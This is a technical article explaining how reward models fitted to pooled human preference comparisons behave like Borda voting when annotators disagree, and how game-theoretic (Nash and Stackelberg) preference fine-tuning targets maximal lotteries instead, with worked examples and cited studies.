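# Game-theoretic preference fine-tuning of language models from conflicting human feedback

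## How reward-model training averages disagreement

Language model training usually includes a stage in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then uses many thousands of these judgements to train the model to produce more of what annotators prefer. The standard method combines everyone's comparisons into one numerical score per response and trains the model to score well. Game-theoretic preference fine-tuning is a family of methods that treats the pooled comparisons as the payoffs of a two-player game, instead of scoring each response. Each player offers a response, and the annotators' preference decides the winner. Training then moves the model towards the game's equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time.

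The choice between the two matters little when annotators share a ranking and differ only through occasional mistakes, but it matters a good deal when they want different things, because a single score then represents a population that has no single view. What the score represents in that case can be derived fairly exactly, and the argument for the game-theoretic approach starts from that result.

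### The standard pipeline

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, and tuning a model means changing its policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate answers that people have written. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness nobody can write down the one correct answer. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so annotators next compare pairs of responses. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model is a network that gives each response a single score r(x, y). Reinforcement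 learning then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores.

Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. An annotator compares two models' answers to a prompt asking who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source, and the annotator prefers this answer. Each such label is one draw from the preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ for prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, x can be omitted from the notation.

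The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects preferences to scores. It assumes that

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 between two scores means an even split. A gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. Only gaps matter: adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Training looks for the reward that makes the recorded labels most likely, which is the same as minimising the loss

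L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and E denotes the average over the data. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small component that returns one number.

The reinforcement-learning stage maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. The number τ sets the price of moving away. Developers include this KL penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint tends to end up exploiting its errors. If the policy can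 take any form at all, the maximum has a closed expression:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the closed expression for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two responses, so the expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

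L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(τ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − τ log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences perfectly. In principle, then, DPO has the same effect on disagreement as a fitted reward.

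### Fitting one score to three groups

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is careful and ranks responses consistently. Suppose three groups of annotators rank three responses to the same prompt. Group 1, with 40% of annotators, ranks them A, B, C. Group 2, with 35%, ranks them B, C, A. Group 3, with 25%, ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B (groups 1 and 3, 65% to 35%), B to C (groups 1 and 2, 75% to 25%) and C to A (groups 2 and 3, 60% to 40%). Voting theorists have known about such cycles since the Marquis de Condorcet described them in the eighteenth century.

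No set of scores can reproduce these figures, as a simple test from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each comparison equal the difference between two scores. Around a closed loop, these differences cancel: (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. The three log-odds would therefore have to sum to zero, but they sum to 0.619 + 1.099 + 0.405 = 2.123.

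A more capable network does not always help either. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the reward model's loss into two terms. The first measures the distinctions between responses that the network's internal representation blurs, and it shrinks as the representation becomes richer. The second measures how far the preferences, as represented by the network, are from fitting any single scale. This term tends to grow, because a finer representation exposes cycles in the preferences that a coarse one hides. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate size.

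Training still returns some set of scores, so it must settle on a compromise, and theory identifies which one. Let D be the distribution that supplies the candidates for comparison. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of winning against an opponent drawn from D,

Borda(y) = E_{z∼D}[P(y ≻ z)],

with a response counting one half against itself. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, whose voting rule it resembles. Suppose that the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any score whatever, that comparisons are unlimited and that the loss has a finite minimum. Then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′): the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF with uniformly sampled pairs, adding a small penalty on large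 scores so that a minimum always exists. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a general D and trace its central identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The proof needs one derivative. At the minimum, no small change in the score of y can lower the loss, and setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

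E_{z∼D}[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_{z∼D}[P(y ≻ z)].

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y, and the right side is its actual average win rate, the Borda score. The fit can be wrong about individual contests, but it gets every response's average right. Let f(t) = E_{z∼D}[σ(t − r(z))] be the predicted average win rate of a response with score t. This function is strictly increasing and is the same for every response, so the identity becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

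Suppose annotators in the three-group example compare all pairs equally often. A wins 65% of its contests with B and 40% of those with C, an average of 52.5%. B averages 55% and C averages 42.5%. The scores that match these averages are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, centred on zero.

| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
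| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

All three predictions are too low by the same 17 points because the fit must match each response's average win rate. If it underestimates A's win rate against B, it must overestimate A's win rate against C by the same amount, and the same constraint applies to B and C. The fit discards the circular part of the pattern. Reward maximisation then picks B, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. The equilibrium of the corresponding game instead divides its probability among all three responses.

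B is not necessarily a mistake, because whichever response is picked, a majority would prefer another. For example, 60% prefer C to A, and 75% prefer B to C. The fewest annotators rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe this result as typical of the Borda rule, which favours broad acceptability over intense or majority support, and they note the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. The Borda rule can be defended as a voting rule, but developers seldom choose it as one and usually adopt it only as a consequence of the loss function they use.

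Small changes in procedure also produce other voting rules. Many developers replace a split among annotators with the majority verdict before fitting, because they regard the minority labels as noise. As Halpern and colleagues note, the fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. In the three-group example, each response wins one contest, so all three receive the same score and the difference between a 75–25 majority and a 60–40 majority is lost.

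The theorem also assumes that the reward model can score each response independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one comparison can worsen another. Ge and colleagues, whose result the same survey reviews, proved that when the score must be a linear function of fixed features, there are populations of annotators for which minimising the loss ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

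### The reward depends on which pairs people compared

The sampling distribution D in the Borda score can decide the outcome. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly, some other way of sampling the same responses yields different score gaps. If the model did fit exactly, the true scores would minimise the loss under any sampling. The gaps therefore depend on D because the model forces preferences onto a single scale that they don't fit, and conflict among annotators is a common cause of the poor fit.

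The three-group example shows how large this effect can be. Every row below uses the same population and changes only how often each response appears as a candidate.

| Share of A, B, C among candidates | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.513 | 0.488 | 0.488 | A |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.508 | 0.433 | 0.533 | C |

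Any of the three responses can get the top score. Candidates usually come from the model itself, so the outcome of a conflict among annotators can depend on how often an earlier version of the model produced each answer. The second row corresponds to a candidate pool that contains A in two wordings and B and C in one each. The extra wording of A moves the top score from B to A, even though no annotator cares about the difference in wording. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially likely with language models, which tend to produce many versions of a few underlying answers. They review a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to responses that resemble many others. It works, but only relative to a chosen measure of how similar two responses are.

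The scale of the scores also depends on how the data is collected, even without any disagreement. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common procedure in which the developer samples N responses, takes the best as the preferred one and pairs it with a rejected one. They assume that every label follows a single hidden quality ranking. If the rejected response comes from a separate random draw, the fitted reward is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that y is the best of N divided by the probability of getting y in a single draw. When each response is rare, this is roughly (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the share of draws no better than y. With the same responses and annotators, the gap between the best response and the median one is then about 0.7 for N = 2 and about 4.9 for N = 8.

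The ranking is preserved in that setting because there is one true ranking to recover. Developers more often use procedures that take the rejected response from the same batch as the preferred one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry form then generally does not hold exactly, though it becomes a better approximation as N grows.

A preference model avoids much of this problem because it takes both responses as input and estimates P(y ≻ y′) directly. With enough data, its estimate for a pair does not depend on how often that pair came up. With limited data, as Munos and colleagues note, any model is more accurate where its training data contains more comparisons.

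### How a small gap decides everything

In the three-group example, B's reward exceeds A's by less than 0.07, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that B is preferred about 52% of the time. A policy trained on these rewards may still produce one response much more often than the other, depending on the KL penalty τ. In the closed-form expression, the odds of B against A are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp((r_B − r_A) / τ).

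Suppose the reference policy produces the three responses equally often. With τ = 1, the tuned policy gives A 35%, B 38% and C 27%. With τ = 0.1, the shares are 33%, 65% and 2%. With τ = 0.01, B gets 99.9%. Without any penalty, B gets 100%, however small its lead, because expected reward is a weighted average of the scores and is largest when all the weight is on the highest score.

A very small change in the mix of annotators can therefore change the model's output completely. Munos and colleagues construct a population with three types of annotator, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. One type prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and another prefers the third to the second. With equal numbers of each type, all three responses have the same score. If the type that prefers the second response to the first becomes slightly rarer,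 maximising the reward without a penalty produces the first response every time, and if it becomes slightly more common, the second. An error in the reward that looks negligible in the scores can in the same way determine which response users see.

Azar and colleagues show that a positive τ is not always enough to prevent this. If every recorded label for a pair favours y over y′, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite and the closed expression gives y′ probability zero for any τ. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. When 80% of annotators prefer y, three independent labels all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The same analysis suggests why RLHF often behaves better in practice. Reward models tend to underfit such data and keep the gaps finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate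 reward model and lacks that protection, so the probability of the minority's preferred response can fall to zero when no recorded label favours it.

### Noise and conflict look alike in pooled comparisons

The usual defence of a single score is that annotators are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes get it wrong. This is plainly true of the question about the South African president, and averaging is the right way to remove such errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the defence precise. They suppose that each response has an average utility across annotators, and that individual judgements scatter around it independently, with the same distribution for every response. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility, so Borda scores and averages give the same ranking.

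Their counterexample concerns an assistant that helps school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. If 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, the reward model learns to leave it out. This lowers average welfare, but the loss can't be detected from the comparisons.

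The same 80 to 20 split can arise in different ways. Every annotator might have the same mild preference, with a score gap of 1.39, and choose the preferred response four times out of five. Or four fifths of annotators might firmly prefer one response, while the rest just as firmly prefer the other. Both populations have the same preference function, so they produce the same fitted reward and tuned policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore treat both as cases of "hidden context", meaning something that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, whether a lapse of attention or the annotator's identity.

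Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains a known conflict, since annotators chose the more helpful response in one set of comparisons and the less harmful response in another. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both combined, without marking which set each comparison came from. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving harmful answers.

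| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against harm, and nobody had decided how much of one to trade for the other.

Telling noise from conflict requires asking the same person more than once. An annotator who sees the same pair twice would give different answers 32% of the time in the population with the shared mild preference, and never in the divided population. Most datasets don't include such repeats. Halpern and colleagues review similar results showing that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly and strongly divided, while two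 comparisons per annotator can be enough under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of preferences.

Where datasets contain repeated items, annotators' ratings are often unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which one annotator had rated closely similar material twice, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. It found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the repeated material was identical. The paper attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions that the annotator had formed on the spot. These shares cover only ratings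 already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show how much feedback in general lacks a real opinion behind it.

Noise from inconsistent annotators does not reliably cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also identify a kind of disagreement that repeated ratings would miss. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be perfectly consistent, and their dispute will look like a conflict of values even though it comes from ambiguous instructions.

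If a preference cycle in the pooled comparisons persists as data accumulate, it is evidence against a shared score with the same noise on every response, because that model never produces cycles. The absence of a cycle does not show that people agree, since majority preferences can form a consistent ranking even in a deeply divided population. A game that uses the preference function as its payoff starts from the same pooled data and has the same ambiguity, but it does not force the data onto a single scale.

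## The preference game and its equilibrium

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, and each policy answers the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first policy's response:

P(π ≻ π′) = E_{y∼π, y′∼π′}[P(y ≻ y′)].

The second player receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). With many prompts, the payoff is averaged over them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Munos and colleagues named their version of the method, Nash learning from human feedback, after this equilibrium.

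The players are policies, not annotators. The annotators' preferences enter the game as fixed numbers, so the equilibrium is not a bargain between groups of people, and the theory does not cover annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the result. The second player's policy represents any alternative that someone might propose in place of the first, and it does not have to be deployed.

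### Why an unbeaten policy exists

Since P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), the game looks the same from both sides, and a policy that plays against itself wins exactly half the time. The rest of the proof comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. In a constant-sum game with finitely many options, in which players may randomise, it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first:

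max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′) = min_π′ max_π P(π ≻ π′).

Let v be the left side, the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any rival. By symmetry, the second player can also guarantee v, which leaves the first player at most 1 − v. The right side is therefore 1 − v, and since the two sides are equal, v = 1/2. A policy π* that attains the maximum satisfies P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π′. If both players use π*, each wins half the time and neither can do better by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

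There are only finitely many responses up to a given length, so the requirement of finitely many options is met. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the existence result to any convex and compact set of policies.

The guarantee holds on average over the policy's possible responses, so for a particular response there may well be another that a majority prefers.

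In practice, developers add the KL penalty for both players:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty slightly weakens the guarantee, because a rival can beat the equilibrium policy in plain comparisons if it diverges further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy does. The rival's win rate then exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra divergence. The examples below omit the penalty.

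### Solving the three-group example

The three-group example is easiest to solve with margins, where a margin is the share who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other. A's margin over B is 0.30 (65% to 35%), B's over C is 0.50 (75% to 25%), and C's over A is 0.20 (60% to 40%).

No single response can be the equilibrium, because each loses to another. A mixture of two responses fails too. Whichever of the two wins their direct contest would, as a rival, tie with itself and beat the other, and so win more than half the time. The equilibrium therefore uses all three, with probabilities a, b and c, and its average margin against each response must be zero:

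- against A: 0.20c − 0.30b = 0, so c = 1.5b
- against B: 0.30a − 0.50c = 0, so a = (5/3)c = 2.5b
- against C: 0.50b − 0.20a = 0, which again gives a = 2.5b

The probabilities sum to one, so 5b = 1. The equilibrium policy gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. The table shows a check of this policy against a rival that always gives the same response.

| Rival's response | Wins from A | Wins from B | Wins from C | Total win rate |
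|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.250 | 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.070 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.180 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 | 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.500 |

A rival that mixes responses gets an average of these results, so it cannot gain either.

Each response's equilibrium probability equals the margin in the contest between the other two, so A gets 0.5 because B beats C by 0.5. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) gives the general solution for three groups of this kind, each smaller than half the population. If the group sizes are α₁, α₂ and α₃, the probabilities are 1 − 2α₃ for A, 1 − 2α₁ for B and 1 − 2α₂ for C. They are not proportional to the shares of annotators who rank each response first, which are 40%, 35% and 25%.

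### When the population changes slightly

In Munos and colleagues' population of three types, a small change in the types' shares reverses the reward solution but moves the equilibrium only slightly. Only one type cares about each contest between two responses, and the margin in that contest equals the type's share. As before, the equilibrium therefore gives each response a probability equal to the share of the type that cares about the contest between the other two. The table varies the share of the type that prefers the second response to the first and keeps the other two types equal in size.

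| Share of that type | Equilibrium (first, second, third response) | Reward maximisation without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | First response every time |
| 33.3% | One third each | Three-way tie |
| 34.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | Second response every time |

When the mix of annotators shifts by two percentage points, the equilibrium moves by no more than two points. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to this mix than reward maximisation is.

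This holds only while the directions of the majorities stay the same. If group 1 in the three-group example grows to 49%, with the other two groups still in a ratio of 7 to 5, the equilibrium is 57.5% A, 2% B and 40.5% C. At 51%, a majority ranks A first, and the equilibrium gives A every time. With only two responses, the equilibrium always jumps from one to the other when the majority changes.

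### Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winners

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. If one exists, the equilibrium policy always gives it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* for the case where no two responses are exactly tied. In that case, an equilibrium can consist of a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

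The Borda winner, which the fitted reward ranks highest, is the best reply to one fixed opponent, the distribution D that supplies the candidates. The equilibrium policy must be preferred at least half the time against every opponent. If the candidates in the three-group example followed the equilibrium mixture, every response would have a Borda score of 50%, and they would all receive the same reward.

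The two solutions can differ even without a cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, ask what a model should answer when two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium. But red wins 70% of its comparisons on average and blue only 60%, so the Borda rule picks red. Blue would win under both rules without green, so including green changes the Borda result even though all five people rank it below red. A defender of the Borda rule would reply that the rankings of green are useful information, because they show that two people put blue last and nobody puts red last.

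| Rule | Three-group example | Colour example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | Blue |
| Borda winner, equal sampling | B | Red |
| Copeland winner | Three-way tie | Blue |
| Equilibrium | 50% A, 20% B, 30% C | Blue |

The Copeland winner, the response that beats the most others by majority vote, matches the equilibrium whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, the Copeland rule often produces a tie. Swamy and colleagues compare reward models to the Copeland rule, whereas the theorem in the previous section leads to Borda. This difference is partly one of definition, because their formula adds up margins. That sum is equivalent to counting wins and losses only if every contest is unanimous or tied. For graded preferences, it gives the Borda ranking.

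### When one player sees the other's answer

In the preference game, neither player sees the other's response before answering. Pásztor and colleagues have the players answer in turn instead, and call this Stackelberg learning from human feedback, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of firms that move in sequence. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees both the prompt and the leader's answer before giving its own. The leader tries to maximise the probability that annotators prefer its answer, and the follower tries to minimise that probability.

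The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the actual answer before replying. Its best choice is the response with the highest minimum win rate. In the three-group example, A wins at least 40% against any reply, B at least 35% and C at least 25%, so the leader gives A. The follower replies with whichever response beats the leader's: C against A, A against B and B against C. The leader's choice is deterministic and easy to reproduce, but it wins only 40% of the time against C, while the equilibrium policy would win 50%.

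The follower is more useful when a single user can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and a user wants A. Independent draws from the equilibrium policy include A 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% of the time after three. A leader and follower that move around the cycle produce A 67% of the time after two attempts and always after three.

Pásztor and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for both roles, prompting the follower to improve the previous answer. Under their preference model, the leader's answers won 50.3% of comparisons with those of a model trained towards the ordinary equilibrium, and the follower's revisions of that model's answers won 59.4%. The follower had an advantage because it worked from a draft, which requires a second generation. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the leader's length-corrected win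 rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, as judged by a language model, was 35.0% and the follower's was 44.6%, compared with 8.8% before training. On instructions that a program can check, however, the follower's accuracy was 61.9% and the leader's was 71.7%, compared with 67.5% for the original model.

### From voting theory to language models

Voting theorists call the equilibrium a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 as a way to choose by lottery when majorities form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn developed its theory in 1984. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues arrived at the same concept in work on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one wins. They called it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues call it the "minimax winner", which is easy to confuse with the minimax voting rule that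 the Stackelberg leader follows. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then proved that Nash learning from human feedback and several of its variants aim at maximal lotteries.

The equilibrium's properties were therefore already known when it was proposed for language models. Some are easy to verify. If two groups of annotators have the same equilibrium policy, no rival beats it in either group, so none beats it when the developer merges their data in any proportion. Swamy and colleagues consider this especially valuable for developers who reuse preference datasets. Similarly, deleting a response that the equilibrium policy never gives, such as green in the colour example, cannot make that policy beatable, because it only removes a possible rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a stronger theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no deterministic voting rule for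 three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the main ones when the conditions apply to lotteries.

Adding an exact clone of one option also leaves the other options' probabilities in a maximal lottery unchanged. If we add a second copy of A to the three-group example, the two copies share A's 50%, while B keeps its 20% and C its 30%. The same addition changed the reward model's choice from B to A.

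This protection does not extend to near-duplicates. As Halpern and colleagues note, adding an approximate clone can change the lottery however close the copy is. Suppose 50.5% of annotators prefer A to B, so the equilibrium always gives A. The developer then adds A′, a slight rewording of A. All but 1% of annotators rank A and A′ on the same side of B. The remaining 1% put A above B and B above A′, so B beats A′ by 50.5% to 49.5%. Suppose also that 60% prefer the wording of A′ to that of A. Now A beats B, B beats A′ and A′ beats A, with margins of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.20. The equilibrium gives B 91% of the time, so a preference about wording has reversed the choice of substance. The example needs a very close contest between A and B, but the preference between the two wordings can be arbitrarily trivial.

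The game can also have more than one equilibrium. If annotators split exactly evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two is unbeaten. Such ties are rare in a large population, and the KL penalty removes the ambiguity by favouring mixtures close to the reference policy.

### Cycles and rewards

The usual argument for the game has three premises: pooled preferences can be cyclic, no reward function can represent a cycle, and the right goal is a policy that no other policy beats.

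The claim about rewards is a theorem. Liu and colleagues require only that the reward match the direction of every majority preference, so that a response with a higher score beats one with a lower score. Such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules it out because scores cannot fall at every step around a loop and return to where they started. If there are no cycles or ties, the majority preferences already rank the responses, and any scores in that order will work. It is enough to check for cycles of three responses, because any longer cycle contains one.

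The theorem addresses only whether a suitable reward exists, and training may not find it. In the colour example, scores that put blue first, red second and green third would get every majority right, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts red first. It therefore matters how often such cases occur, as well as how often cycles do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives some indication of this. In a large collection of rankings, the Borda rule picked the Condorcet winner in 88% of the cases where one existed, and in 77% of such cases for rankings from Formula 1 racing.

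A cycle does not always affect the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, by majorities of 51% to 53%. No reward function can represent these preferences, but the equilibrium is to always give the fourth response.

### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many responses. They first assume impartial culture, under which each annotator independently draws a ranking at random from all possible rankings. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and n responses, and almost as fast as 1/n for a large odd number of annotators. A later version of the paper extends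 these results to the Luce model, in which annotators build their rankings from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. This allows some responses to be better than others, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds.

These results concern the majority verdicts of a small panel, while the preference function describes the population from which the panel is drawn, so they are weaker evidence about disagreement than they seem. Under impartial culture, that population splits evenly on every pair, so it has no cycle, and a reward that scores all responses equally fits it perfectly. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers a response with weight u to one with weight u′ is u / (u + u′), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with r = log u. In both cases, the cycles come from chance in which annotators are chosen, and in a larger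 panel they either disappear or have margins that shrink towards zero. A game built on a small panel's majority votes could therefore mix responses because of sampling noise alone.

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) treats every way of dividing a large population among the six possible rankings of three options as equally likely, and finds that exactly one division in 16 has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues get about 6% in a simulation of the same problem. Real populations are unlikely to be spread so evenly over the possible divisions, so this figure is a benchmark rather than an estimate of how often they lack a Condorcet winner.

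Votes by real people suggest that how often a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on the subject. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found one in all but two of 538 US elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 internet polls. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, the share was 86% overall and 37% for rankings of cities. When there is no Condorcet winner, the cause can be a tie instead of a cycle, particularly with few voters. Elections also have only a handful of candidates, while a language model can produce any number of responses to a prompt, which creates more opportunities for cycles.

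Most direct measurements on model responses use AI judges. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to 100 prompts and had Qwen3-14B compare them in pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged repeated verdicts to reduce noise. The judge's preferences often formed cycles once each prompt had enough responses, and often no response was a Condorcet winner. Asking the judge about each item of a checklist separately, instead of for one overall verdict, reduced both problems but did not remove them.

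Such cycles matter to anyone who trains on an AI judge's verdicts, but they aren't evidence that people disagree, since they come from a single judge. The mechanism may still be similar. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can mix several orderings, each internally consistent, and that pooling them produces cycles just as pooling different people's preferences does.

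Pásztor and colleagues come closer to modelling a population of annotators. They trained five reward models on human ratings, one for each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and gave each model one vote. With 20 responses per prompt, the majority preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. Some of these cycles are probably errors, since the models' accuracies ranged from 59% to 78%. The other 43% of prompts had no cycle. If coin tosses decided every majority, 20 responses would practically never be free of cycles, so even these five quite different criteria agree far more than random rankings would.

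Other datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on cycles constructed by switching between rating criteria from one comparison to the next. This test can show that a model can learn a cycle, but not how often cycles occur.

Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for human annotators of model responses. Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to this because it rarely includes many people's judgements of all three pairs among the same three responses. It takes about a hundred independent judgements per pair to distinguish a 60–40 majority clearly from an even split, and a cycle requires three such majorities. It is well established that pooled preferences can be cyclic, but nobody yet knows how often they are on the prompts that people give to language models.

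Whether a policy should be unbeaten is a value judgement that neither theorems nor measurements can settle. The appeal of an unbeaten policy is that any other policy would lose to some alternative in more than half of all comparisons. Critics object that a comparison counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, and that a narrow majority can determine the outcome entirely.

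## What the equilibrium gives majorities and minorities

Supporters of the preference game argue that it treats conflicting groups better than a single reward does. Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium preserves the preferences of minorities because it can divide its probability among several responses. This can only hold for prompts where the equilibrium does divide its probability.

### When the equilibrium mixes

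Without exact ties, the equilibrium policy mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose y is a Condorcet winner. Always giving y beats any policy that sometimes gives something else, because it ties when both policies give y and wins a majority otherwise. The equilibrium policy must therefore always give y. Conversely, if an equilibrium policy always gives the same response, no other response can beat that one. Since there are no ties, it beats all the others, so it is a Condorcet winner.

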